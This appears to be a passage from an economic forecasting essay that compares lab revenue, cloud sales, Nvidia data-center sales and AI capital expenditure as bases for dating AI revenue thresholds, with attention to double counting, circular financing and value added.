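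Changes in what a company sells, or how it charges, can have the same effect as a change of definition. In June, Microsoft began charging by usage for its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, which helped Azure grow faster than expected that quarter. Google used to rent out its AI chips, called TPUs, only in its own cloud. It now also sells TPU systems for customers to install in their own data centers, and counts those sales as cloud revenue.

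Kurian called the TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth. Google probably receives most of the revenue from a sale at delivery, whereas revenue from a rental arrives over several years, so a quarter of strong hardware sales could make 103% growth hard to repeat. Some buyers are cloud providers that will rent the systems out, so adding up cloud providers' revenue counts some of the money twice.

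### Checking lab forecasts against cloud sales

Cloud AI revenue can't support a date for transformative AI on its own, because the only usable growth factor comes from one company. The providers' total sales are more useful as a check on forecasts based on lab revenue, since labs need computing power to earn anything.

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was about 22% of the four providers' cloud sales. If the labs' revenue grows 4.7x a year from October's $131 billion, it will reach $1 trillion in early 2028. If the four providers keep growing 1.59x a year, their cloud sales will then be about $945 billion a year, including services unrelated to AI. Lab revenue would exceed the four providers' combined cloud sales, and the ratio between them would have risen almost fivefold in a year and a half.

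That isn't impossible. Labs could take over capacity from other customers, earn much more from each processor, or use data centers outside these four clouds. Cloud growth could also speed up, but Jassy expects AWS to grow only about 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. Even if it kept up that pace, AWS would not reach $1 trillion until late 2031.

Slower growth at the labs is easier to reconcile with these figures. If the labs' revenue keeps growing at the August to October 2026 rate of 2.4x a year, it would reach $1 trillion in early 2029. The four providers would then be selling about $1.5 trillion a year, so the labs' revenue would be about two-thirds of cloud sales. That ratio would still have to triple, but over two and a half years instead of one and a half.

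## Extrapolating chip sales and data-center spending

Cloud providers need processors to rent out, and they buy more of them from Nvidia than from any other company. Nvidia publishes its data-center revenue every quarter, so chip sales are easier to measure than the AI revenue of labs or cloud providers. But chip sales are less directly tied to customers' use of AI, and orders can grow because buyers expect demand that hasn't arrived yet.

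### Nvidia's data-center revenue

Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. At that rate, it would total $430 billion a year, more than three times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. For the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $193.7 billion, up 68%, which implies about $115 billion the year before.

| Period | Data-center revenue (billions of dollars) | Growth from a year earlier |
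|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | 115 | |
| Year to January 2026 | 193.7 | 1.68x |
| Quarter to January 2025 | 35.6 | 1.93x |
| Quarter to October 2025 | 51.2 | 1.66x |
| Quarter to January 2026 | 62.3 | 1.75x |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 89.0 | 2.17x |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 107.6 | 2.10x |

Growth slowed during 2025, from the 93% Nvidia (2025) reported in February to the 66% it reported in November. By August 2026 it had risen to 117% (Nvidia, 2026).

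This acceleration came from buyers other than the largest cloud companies. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists $60.1 billion in sales to the largest cloud companies in the latest quarter and $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Sales to the second group had risen 195%, from about $16 billion a year earlier. That leaves $35 billion for the large cloud companies in the earlier quarter, so their purchases grew 1.7x. The groups are based on who buys the chips, not who uses them, so when Meta rents processors from CoreWeave, a smaller AI cloud, the chips presumably count in the second group.

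Extending the two groups separately gives growth of 2.26x over the next year, which is more than Nvidia expects. In August, the company forecast 70% growth for the fiscal year ending in January 2028, when analysts expected 44% (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). It raised the forecast to 75% in November (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*) and repeated that figure on December 1 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*). Chief executive Jensen Huang said in August that demand was growing much faster than 70% and that supply set the limit. The forecast is therefore mainly evidence about how many chips Nvidia can get made.

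Nvidia's next quarter could mislead forecasters because it has 14 weeks instead of 13. The company expects total revenue of $130 billion, 12% more than in the October quarter. Over 13 weeks, that comes to about $121 billion, a rise of only 4%. Annualized, growth is 1.6x a year with the extra week and 1.2x without it. Even 1.6x may be too low, since Nvidia had forecast $108 billion for the October quarter and took in $115.8 billion.

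### Other chip makers and capital expenditure

AMD sells processors that compete with Nvidia's, and Broadcom helps Google and other companies design and produce their own. A chip series should include the AI revenue of both. It should not include TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, because those three pay TSMC out of revenue the series already counts.

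Counting TSMC's sales to Nvidia twice mostly inflates the level of sales, and has little effect on their growth. Nvidia's cost of revenue, which includes what it pays TSMC, memory makers and other suppliers, is an upper bound on this double count. It was $62.5 billion on sales of $215.9 billion in the year to January 2026. Adding all of it to Nvidia's sales would overstate them by 29%, compared with 25% the year before, so the growth factor would rise only from 1.65x to 1.71x.

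Leaving out AMD and Broadcom also makes total sales too low without much changing their growth rate, unless the two companies are growing at a very different pace from Nvidia. If the missing companies earned a quarter as much as Nvidia's data-center business, a forecast that assumes growth of 2.1x a year would be nearly four months late. At 4.7x a year, it would be less than two months late.

A switch from Nvidia's processors to chips that cloud companies design themselves is harder to account for. Nvidia keeps about $75 of every $100 in sales as gross profit. Amazon doesn't pay itself that profit when it installs its own Trainium chips, so the same computing power adds much less to chip sales. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had Trainium chips at one Amazon campus with about as much computing power as 500,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 processors. If more labs switch to chips like Trainium,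 chip revenue will grow more slowly than computing power.

Capital expenditure avoids this problem because it includes whatever the buyer spends on chips, whoever designed them, plus buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI capital expenditure will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. The large cloud companies have been raising theirs by about 70% a year, which matches the growth of their purchases from Nvidia. This spending includes chips, so a forecaster should use one series or the other, not both added together.

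The table extrapolates both chip sales and data-center spending. The Nvidia rows start from $430 billion in mid-September 2026, the middle of the latest quarter. The last row starts from $1 trillion at the end of 2026 and assumes that all AI capital expenditure grows at the rate that the large cloud companies' capital expenditure has grown.

| Series | Growth factor | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion |
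|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia data centers, growth over the latest year | 2.10x | October 2027 | December 2030 | January 2034 |
| Nvidia data centers, growth in the company's forecast | 1.75x | March 2028 | April 2032 | June 2036 |
| Nvidia data centers, growth in fiscal 2026 | 1.68x | April 2028 | October 2032 | March 2037 |
| AI capital expenditure | 1.7x | End of 2026 | May 2031 | September 2035 |

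Nvidia's faster curve, which grows 2.1x a year, passes $1 trillion five months before the two labs' combined revenue does if that revenue grows 4.4x a year, but it passes $100 trillion almost three years after the labs do. If the labs keep growing at 2.4x a year, their pace since July, they reach $100 trillion slightly later than Nvidia does on this curve.

Because this series grows so slowly, small disagreements about its growth rate change the forecast a great deal. At the 44% growth analysts forecast, the series would have reached $100 trillion in 2041, five years later than at Nvidia's 75%. Nvidia's growth has also changed abruptly before. Its AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, then settled at about 70% growth a year, according to Epoch AI.

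A company can also spend $1 trillion on data centers even if customers have not paid that much for AI. If a forecaster based the threshold on what customers would pay for very capable AI, capital expenditure reaching that threshold around the end of 2026 would not be evidence that such AI exists.

### Why chip sales start higher and grow more slowly

Buyers pay for a chip up front and use it for years. Nvidia books the whole price at once, but a cloud provider earns it back gradually in rent, and a lab earns revenue only as customers use its models. So while the industry is expanding, this year's chip sales look large relative to this year's AI revenue.

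Many of the chips that have been sold are also not yet in use. Nvidia can book revenue when it sells to a server maker, before any cloud provider has received the equipment, and installation takes more time. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months after delivery to start earning money from hardware, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in use by then if chips take one quarter after sale to start running, or about 12 million if they take two.

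If the delay between selling chips and using them is constant, chip sales only run a few months ahead of the computing power in use. A change in the delay would affect the extrapolation more, as would a burst of orders from buyers who fear shortages.

Nvidia is also buying ahead. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. The new total equals more than three years of costs at the latest quarter's rate, or a little under two years if costs grow 75% a year. Nvidia presumably expects orders to keep rising, but these commitments are evidence of expected sales, not of what AI users are paying.

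Because chips last for years, chip sales depend on how much computing power the industry is adding, not on how much it already has. Suppose the industry has 1 unit of computing power and triples it to 3 by buying 2 units. To triple it again, the industry must buy 6 more, so chip sales triple too. If it only doubles its computing power, it buys 3 units, and sales rise by half. If it adds only 50%, it buys 1.5 units, and sales fall by a quarter even though total computing power is still growing. If growth in AI use slowed, growth in chip sales would therefore slow much more sharply, or sales would fall.

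Labs also use many of their chips for research and training, which bring in no immediate revenue. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. It expects only about $35 billion in revenue for the year.

The frontier labs probably use less than half of the world's AI chips, even counting xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%.

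Epoch converted the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centers, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using the specifications of the chips OpenAI was likely to have. It got a similar number from press reports that OpenAI had spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. The estimates for Anthropic, Google and Meta are less reliable. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch roughly guesses that their frontier labs use half of that share. The rest runs Google's cloud business and the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements.

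Nvidia's own estimate of the labs' share is even lower. Finance chief Colette Kress expects the major frontier labs to contribute about 15% of its data-center revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). This figure measures a different quantity from Epoch's, since Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips, and it depends on how Nvidia counts chips that labs rent from cloud providers. Nvidia also has a reason to prefer a low number, because investors worry that the company depends too much on a few labs. But both estimates imply that Nvidia's sales could grow for a long time from uses that add nothing to lab revenue.

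### From computing power to lab revenue

In February, Huang told investors that "compute is revenues," as Fortune (2026) reported. The connection is real, but several things can change between the chip and the customer. For any group of labs,

lab revenue = world computing power × labs' share of it × part serving customers × revenue per unit serving customers

The growth factors of the four terms multiply in the same way, so lab revenue can grow faster than the world's computing power only while at least one of the other three terms is rising.

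World computing power grows faster than spending on chips, because newer chips do more computation per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that this improves by about 30% a year. If Nvidia's chips improve at that typical rate, its 2.1x sales growth would mean about 2.7x growth in the computing power it sells.

OpenAI is the easiest lab to check. The table divides OpenAI's run rate by Epoch's estimates of its computing power. This combines the last two terms, because OpenAI doesn't regularly publish how much of its computing power serves customers.

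| End of | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Run rate (billions of dollars) | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100,000 | 2 | $20,000 |
| 2024 | 400,000 | 5.5 | $14,000 |
| 2025 | 1,700,000 | 21 | $12,000 |

OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, while its revenue grew about tenfold. On these figures, the increase in computing power accounts for all of the revenue growth, and revenue per unit of computing power fell by more than a third. OpenAI may have used a larger share of its computing power for research, or earned less from each unit that served customers. The computing figures are approximate and exclude what Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, but only a large error would turn the decline into a rise.

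In 2025, the world's AI computing power tripled, OpenAI's share of it rose about 1.4-fold, and OpenAI's revenue per unit of computing power fell by a tenth. Multiplying these changes gives the 3.8x growth in OpenAI's revenue. On a log scale, more than a quarter of that growth came from OpenAI's larger share of computing power.

Anthropic's growth in 2026 was somewhat different, because revenue rose faster than spending on computing power. Epoch AI cites reports that the company would double that spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. Revenue rose from $4.73 billion to $11.6 billion, so revenue per dollar of computing rose by a little over a fifth. Rental prices for processors were also rising, which suggests that revenue per unit of computing power rose by more than that. Even so, about three-quarters of the growth came from spending more on computing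 power. The gain per unit is also far smaller than tenfold annual growth would require in later years, which was the objection Larsen's reader had raised.

#### Which terms have a ceiling

The labs' share of the world's computing power can't exceed 100%. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% at the end of 2025, so taking all of it would multiply their computing power by five to seven. They could approach that limit quickly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start at 20% and their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, so their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five.

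A wider group of labs would reach the limit sooner. If the five largest developers together hold 45% and their computing power grows faster than the world total by the same ratio, their share would reach 100% in less than three years. A lab can also gain share without anyone selling new chips. For example, Anthropic agreed to rent a data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI, which moves computing power from one frontier lab to another.

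The share of a lab's computing power that serves customers also can't exceed 100%. A lab that uses 40% for customers can raise its revenue at most 2.5-fold by moving the rest from research, and it would then have no computing power left to train its next model.

Revenue per unit has no such ceiling. Better software can serve more customers with the same chips, and a more capable model can do work for which customers pay more, but competition pushes revenue per unit down. Revenue per unit is therefore the most important unknown for high thresholds. If the world's computing power keeps tripling every year after the labs' share and the part serving customers stop rising, revenue per unit must rise by 57% a year for lab revenue to grow 4.7x a year. In OpenAI's figures for 2023 to 2025, revenue per unit fell.

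Growth in world computing power has no fixed ceiling either, but it is becoming expensive. Epoch AI calculates that if the labs can no longer increase their share of that computing power, quadrupling their own each year would require capital expenditure to more than double annually, even allowing for better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, doubling every year gives $16 trillion in 2031, about 15% of today's gross world product. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

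That is a reason to expect lab revenue to slow, but not proof that it will. A forecaster who believes AI will soon transform the economy can reply that the transformation would generate the money for the chips. AI could also improve even if spending on computing power stopped accelerating, since flat spending still adds to the stock of chips for years.

### The revenue needed to pay for the chips

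Instead of extending chip sales, some investors have used them to work out how much customers would have to spend on AI. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, made the best-known calculation in 2024, in Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question*:

1. Take Nvidia's expected annual revenue, which his total implies was about $150 billion.
2. Double it, because processors make up half the cost of a data center. Energy, buildings and backup generators make up the rest.
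3. Double it again, so that whoever rents the processors and sells AI to customers can earn a 50% gross margin.

The result is $600 billion, up from $200 billion when Cahn did the same calculation in September 2023. OpenAI, by far the largest seller of AI, was earning only $3.4 billion a year in 2024. Cahn generously assumed $10 billion of new AI revenue each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta and $5 billion each for six other companies, but the total was still about $500 billion short.

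Required revenue is the amount that chip buyers would need from their customers to make a normal profit. It is not a forecast, because chip buyers can lose money, and Cahn thought many would. He compared the spending to the building of the railroads, which ruined many investors, and argued that data-center owners would have less power over prices than a railroad with the only line between two cities. He also expected better chips to quickly reduce the value of old ones.

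Extrapolating required revenue as if it were actual revenue gives absurd dates. Required revenue tripled in the nine months between Cahn's two calculations, a rate of 4.3x a year, which would take it to $100 trillion by the end of 2027. Repeating Cahn's calculation with Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to July 2026 gives required revenue of about $1.4 trillion, roughly eight times the estimated $175 billion that final customers were spending on generative AI in June.

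This gap is less serious than it looks, because the $600 billion was the revenue needed to pay for one year's chips, and those chips earn money over several years. If AI revenue is growing severalfold a year, most of the revenue over that period will come in the later years. Some buyers also don't need separate AI revenue. Meta, for example, can earn back the cost of its processors by using them to choose advertisements better.

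Cahn's expectation of falling prices has been wrong so far. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI processors rose about 30% in early 2026, and Oracle has renewed contracts for mostly four-year-old processors at higher prices. These increases are evidence that customers want the capacity, but they don't show whether customers will pay enough to cover the much larger purchases of 2026.

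Multiplying chip sales by four adds no information about growth. The new series grows at the same rate as Nvidia's, so at 2.1x a year it reaches every threshold 1.9 years earlier.

### Circular financing

A chip maker can also fund some of its own sales by investing in a lab or cloud company that uses the money to buy or rent the chip maker's processors. Critics call this circular financing, though the chips and the booked revenue are real. In 2025, Nvidia said it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, GamesBeat reported.

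As with other overcounts, this distorts the slope only when the share of sales that the seller funds changes. If that share rises from φ₀ to φ₁ over a year, reported growth exceeds growth in sales funded by others by a factor of

(1 − φ₀) / (1 − φ₁)

Nvidia's investments in other companies could inflate the growth of its data-center sales. It spent $1.5 billion on stakes in private companies in the year to January 2025 and $17.5 billion in the year after. If every dollar had come back as data-center orders in the same year, the share of data-center sales funded by Nvidia would have risen from 1.3% to 9%. Sales funded by others would have grown 1.55x, compared with the reported 1.68x for all data-center sales. At the lower rate, a tenfold rise would take 5.3 years instead of 4.4.

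Some of those companies don't buy many chips, and others spend the money over several years, so the true effect was probably smaller. But a lab or cloud company can borrow against new equity and buy more chips than the investment alone would pay for, which would make the effect larger.

Nvidia can support orders through guarantees without paying anything at first. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia's guarantees to partners could cost it up to $118 billion, including up to $105 billion for data centers in Ohio where OpenAI will rent Nvidia's processors. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) explains that Nvidia is guaranteeing what the data centers will be worth, not OpenAI's rent. This lowers lenders' risk in financing the project, and Nvidia sells the chips. Any payments would come later, probably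 when demand for computing power had fallen and Nvidia's sales were already suffering.

The Federal Reserve described the same pattern in its November 2026 financial stability report, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Chip makers often guarantee the resale value of processors that smaller companies use as collateral, and often own shares in those companies. The Fed warned that the chip makers' exposure to a downturn may be much larger than the debts on their balance sheets. By October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023.

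Kress told investors in August that Nvidia sees its support for the labs differently, Gerut reports. She said that the labs lack computing power, not customers, and that she expects them to become the largest technology companies in history. Anthropic can cover its adjusted operating costs from customers' payments, which supports her argument. The argument is weaker for OpenAI, which depends more on investors, and for smaller cloud companies that borrow to buy chips they have not yet rented out.

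Investments and guarantees of this kind can raise chip sales for years before anyone learns whether customers will pay enough for the computing power. If Nvidia then stopped supporting its buyers, its reported sales growth would fall below the growth in sales that others fund. Extrapolating the earlier growth would make the forecast date too early, while extrapolating from the drop could easily make it too late.

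## Counting each dollar once across the supply chain

Lab revenue, cloud revenue and chip sales contain many of the same dollars, so a forecaster can't add them up to get one figure for the whole AI stack, from chip makers to application makers. National statisticians have the same problem with bread, since a baker's sales include the price of the flour. They solve it by counting value added, which is a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies. GDP is the sum of value added across the economy.

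### A $100 purchase

Suppose a consumer pays an app maker $100 for an AI service. The app maker pays a lab $60 to use its model, and the lab pays a cloud provider $30 for computing power. The provider uses up $15 of chips, and the chip designer pays $5 of that to the foundry that manufactures them. In the simplest case, the provider buys the chips and uses them up in the same year, as it does with electricity. The last two columns of the table show what happens if it buys three years of chips at once.

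| Company | Sales | Value added | Sales, three years of chips | Value added, three years of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App maker | $100 | $40 | $100 | $40 |
| Lab | $60 | $30 | $60 | $30 |
| Cloud provider | $30 | $15 | $30 | $30 |
| Chip designer | $15 | $10 | $45 | $30 |
| Foundry | $5 | $5 | $15 | $15 |
| Total | $210 | $100 | $250 | $145 |

In the simple case, the five companies' sales add up to $210, although the consumer spent only $100. The foundry's $5 is counted in all five companies' sales. Total value added is $100, because each payment between companies raises the seller's value added and lowers the buyer's by the same amount, leaving only the consumer's payment.

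A forecaster whose threshold is a share of world GDP should therefore compare it with value added or final spending, not summed sales. If the whole AI stack had the proportions in this example, its summed sales would equal world GDP when AI produced only 48% of world GDP. If revenue tripled every year, using summed sales would make the forecast eight months too early.

### Chips that last for years

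If the provider buys three years' supply of chips at once, it pays $45, of which $15 goes to the foundry, and summed sales rise to $250. The consumer still spends $100, but GDP records $145. Statisticians treat equipment that lasts longer than a year as investment and add it to consumer spending, so they don't subtract the chips from the provider's value added. (GDP here means the whole world's. If the foundry is in Taiwan, its $15 belongs to Taiwan's GDP.)

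If the provider buys no chips in the next two years, GDP falls back to $100 a year. Over the three years, GDP totals $345 and the consumer spends $300. The extra $45 is the chips, which GDP counts once when the provider buys them and again in the price of the AI service. Subtracting $15 a year for wear on the chips would bring the total back to $300, but GDP is a gross measure, so it doesn't subtract wear.

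The choice between $100 and $145 depends on what the threshold is for. If it marks the point at which AI does a large part of the world's work, $100 is the better figure, because the investment mainly shows that the provider expects to sell AI later.

Actual investment is much larger relative to customer spending than in the example. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that capital expenditure at Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was $412 billion in 2025, about 1.31% of US GDP. Cobazpost's *Next 24 months in AI* (2025) cites Exponential View's estimate that the generative AI sector earned around $60 billion that year. Not all of the $412 billion was for AI, but a forecaster who counted all AI activity in 2025 would mostly have been measuring investment.

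Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, propose an "AI GDP" that would track the whole sector, which is currently scattered across industry statistics. Their preliminary figure for the United States in 2025, as quoted by Global Advisors, is about $250 billion. This is four times Exponential View's estimate, presumably because it includes much of the spending on data centers.

*Measuring the AI Economy* also reports that quality-adjusted AI GDP grew by more than 2,500% in both 2024 and 2025. Quality adjustment counts cheaper or better AI as more output, even when customers pay the same amount. At that rate the series would grow a thousandfold in about two years, but a forecaster can't compare it with a threshold in ordinary dollars.

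### When the customer is a business

Now suppose an accounting firm pays the $100. The AI stack's sales and value added stay the same, but the purchase becomes an intermediate input, something one business buys to produce what it sells. Final spending now includes the accounting firm's services, whose price covers the cost of the AI.

The effect on GDP depends on what the firm does with the AI. If the firm stops paying $100 to a data-entry company and its own sales don't change, GDP stays the same, because the AI stack's value added has replaced the data-entry company's. If the AI lets the firm sell $250 of extra services, GDP rises by $250, of which $100 comes from the AI stack and $150 from the firm. If competition forces the firm to pass its savings on to clients, GDP in current dollars could fall. You and Bye leave open exactly how AI revenue relates to GDP, though they expect a new industry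 earning more than $10 trillion a year to affect the economy dramatically.

A forecaster can still calculate AI's share of GDP, since the AI stack's value added is $100 in all three cases. But the calculation has to include what businesses pay, so end-customer revenue means payments from any buyer outside the stack, whether a household or a company.

It is sometimes hard to tell where the AI supply chain ends. A bank that builds a chatbot for its own customers on a lab's model is an end customer, so its payment to the lab counts in full. If a startup sells the bank the same chatbot, the bank's payment to the startup counts and the startup's payment to the lab does not.

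### When double counting changes the slope

Summed sales grow at the same rate as customer spending if each company's sales stay in the same proportion to that spending. They grow faster if the provider starts buying chips in advance, which moves the chain from the first version of the example to the second. If that happens within a year in which customer spending triples, summed sales grow by 3 × 250/210, or about 3.6x. Extrapolating that rate instead of 3x a year puts a thousandfold rise about ten months too early.

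Resellers can have the same effect. Suppose half of the app maker's customers start buying through a reseller that keeps $15 of every $100 and passes on the rest. For each $100 that customers spend, summed sales rise from $210 to an average of about $253, nearly the same increase that buying chips early caused.

Summed sales can also grow more slowly than customer spending. If the lab sells its own app, the $60 payment between the app maker and the lab disappears, and summed sales fall from $210 to $150. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving toward selling their own apps, with products such as Claude Code and Codex. They are also investing in their own data centers, which would remove payments to cloud providers.

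In practice, total payments exceed what customers pay by even more than in the example. DeLong reports in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* that customers paid about $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia received $81.6 billion and other chip designers about $15 billion, and the designers paid TSMC $22 billion. These payments total about $149 billion, five times what customers paid, not counting payments between app makers, labs and cloud providers.

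Most of that chip spending was for future use. Exponential View put the quarter's depreciation on AI data centers and chips, the part of their cost used up in those three months, at about $21 billion. Spending on new chips was therefore more than four times that depreciation. By November, Warren and Gildea (2026) estimated in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* that AI infrastructure revenue was 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers in service. Revenue would have to grow 64% a year to also cover the data centers committed for the next two years.

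Double counting currently makes revenue growth look too slow, because chip sales are growing more slowly than customer spending. If customer spending grows 3.3x a year and sales by chip designers and TSMC grow 2.1x, which is Nvidia's recent pace, the $149 billion total grows only about 2.3x. Extending the total at that rate makes the date for $1 trillion more than a year too early and the date for $100 trillion about five months too late, so a forecaster can't correct for double counting by moving every date by the same number of months.

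### Exponential View's estimate

In June 2026 Exponential View published *The State of the AI Economy*, a study that tries to count each dollar of generative AI spending once. Its founder, Azeem Azhar, described the method in Excess Returns' *Azeem Azhar on Where AI Value Will Accrue*:

1. The team estimated revenue for about a thousand companies that sell generative AI, using filings where they existed and press reports or leaks elsewhere. It gave each number a confidence rating.
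2. It built financial models of the labs and of the AI businesses inside Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which don't report them consistently. These models estimate how much of its revenue each company passes on to suppliers.
3. It removed the passed-on amounts, so that $10 spent with Anthropic doesn't count again when Anthropic pays Google or Amazon.
4. It compared the result with the number of chips and gigawatts that companies have, to see whether their computing power could plausibly earn that much.

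The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, written after a session with the study's co-author William Gildea, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 to the coding company Cursor. Cursor pays about $60 of that to Anthropic or OpenAI, which in turn pays about $30 to a cloud provider. Adding the three companies' revenue would give $190, but the study counts $40 for Cursor, $30 for the lab and $30 for the cloud provider. The study leaves out chips, which it treats as capital expenditure.

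The study put revenue outside China at $110 billion for the twelve months to June 2026. June's revenue, scaled up to a year, was about $175 billion. Kostov's *The State of the AI Economy*, a summary on a forum for financial analysts, reports that quarterly growth had held at around 35% for over a year, which is 3.3x a year.

The ratio between the two totals is 1.59. Under steady growth of 3.3x, the formula for run rate and trailing revenue gives 1.72, or about 1.63 after adjusting for June's revenue reflecting the run rate at mid-month. The totals fit the reported growth. The same growth implies revenue of about $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $60 billion in calendar 2025, which match the figures above. However, all of these numbers come from Exponential View, so their agreement doesn't show that the level of revenue is right.

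Kostov's summary also makes the two totals easy to misuse, because it presents them as revenue for 2025 and expected revenue for 2026, which would mean growth of only 1.6x a year. At that rate, a thousandfold rise would take about 15 years, compared with less than six at the study's actual rate.

The AI Daily Brief's *How Big Is the AI Economy?* (2026) reports that AI revenue is equivalent to 0.42% of US GDP. The study was right to use deduplicated revenue for this comparison, but the revenue figure covers every country except China. The same revenue would be a little over 0.1% of gross world product.

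#### Objections to the study

Few AI companies publish monthly revenue, so the study's June figure probably relies more on the team's own modeling than the twelve-month total does. This is a better reason for caution than technology writer Ed Zitron's accusation, in *The AI Industry Is Losing*, that the study annualized revenue to make the industry look bigger. The study also published the trailing total, and switching between the annualized and trailing figures moves a forecast by less than five months at 3.3x growth. Zitron later used the $110 billion figure in Where's Your Ed At's *AI Is Getting Way Too Expensive* to argue that the industry is small.

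Zitron also complains that nobody outside Exponential View can check how it removed the duplicates. Azhar says the 65-page study has five pages on methodology, but readers would also need the estimates for individual companies to reproduce the total. Azhar accepts that the work is not an audit.

Zitron's most important objection is that the total includes the labs' spending on computing power as well as their revenue. Azhar confirms part of this, saying that the $110 billion includes what OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs pay cloud providers for training. If the lab in the earlier example also spent $20 training its next model, the consumer would still have paid $100, but the study would count $120.

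National accounts might record the extra $20 as investment, since the lab will use the model for some time. But no customer has paid for the new model yet, so the study's total is higher than end-customer revenue. This probably helps explain why cloud providers receive 82% of deduplicated revenue in The Business Engineer's summary but only $30 of the $100 in its Cursor example. Customers who rent computing power directly from cloud providers would also raise the 82% share.

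The study's summaries don't give the share of the total that is for training. If that share were a quarter, removing it would delay a forecast by about three months at 3.3x annual growth.

Zitron's own estimate errs in the other direction by overstating OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the $110 billion. He says the two labs account for at least 68%, but the shares he calculates for them, 40% and 18.4%, add up to about 58%. He also adds each lab's full revenue to its full spending on computing power, so he double-counts any customer money the lab paid to cloud providers. Customers paid the two labs about $40 billion in the year to June, a little over a third of the $110 billion.

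#### The November figures

In November, *Madness and mayhem* (Azhar, 2026) put AI revenue at $188 billion for the twelve months to October and the run rate at $345 billion, 4.2 times its level a year earlier. A forecaster who compared the new run rate with June's $175 billion would find that revenue had almost doubled in four months, a pace of 7.7x a year.

Either growth sped up sharply after June or the June estimate was too low. With steady growth of 4.2x, the June run rate would have been about $214 billion. October's run rate was 1.84 times trailing revenue. Steady growth would give a ratio of about 1.8, and a sudden acceleration from June's published figures would give about 1.95, which suggests that the June estimate was low. Azhar had also said that the team's earlier forecasts for June were too low, particularly because Anthropic did so well. The difference between 1.8 and 1.95 is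 small, but using the growth rate within one edition of the estimate is still safer than comparing two editions.

### Why published figures differ fortyfold

Published figures for the size of the AI market differ by far more than these revisions. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) compares four figures that people quote for 2025. The lowest is from Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The highest, from the research firm Gartner, is 40 times as large.

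| Source | 2025 figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | $37 billion | What US businesses say they spend on generative AI |
| Dubach's sum of suppliers | $100–135 billion | Disclosed or reported AI run rates of 68 suppliers, without chips or resale |
| IDC | $307 billion | Businesses' worldwide spending on AI software, services and bundled hardware |
| Gartner | $1,478 billion | All of that, plus chips, servers and any phone or PC with AI features |

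The fortyfold spread is the product of three smaller ones. Gartner's figure is 4.8 times IDC's, IDC's is 2.5 times the middle of Dubach's range, and the middle of his range is 3.3 times Menlo's.

Gartner's total includes $298 billion for smartphones and $90 billion for PCs. A $1,200 phone whose camera has an AI filter adds $1,200 to Gartner's total and nothing to IDC's. Generative AI models, the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic, account for $14.2 billion, less than 1% of Gartner's total. Gartner also lists $209 billion of AI chips and $268 billion of AI servers as separate items. Unless it subtracts the chips from the price of the servers that contain them, it counts some of the chips twice.

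IDC's figure is higher than Dubach's mainly because IDC measures what buyers pay, including payments to the consultants who install the software and the middlemen who sell it. Dubach counts only the revenue that AI suppliers report. Menlo's figure is lower still because it covers one country and excludes consumers. It also leaves out chips, running models on cloud services, and AI features inside existing software.

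Dubach recommends Gartner's total for judging whether AI is changing the economy, because it measures what people spend on products with AI in them. It seems a poor choice for a revenue threshold, because most buyers of a phone with an AI filter would have bought a phone anyway, and the total had already passed $1 trillion in 2025.

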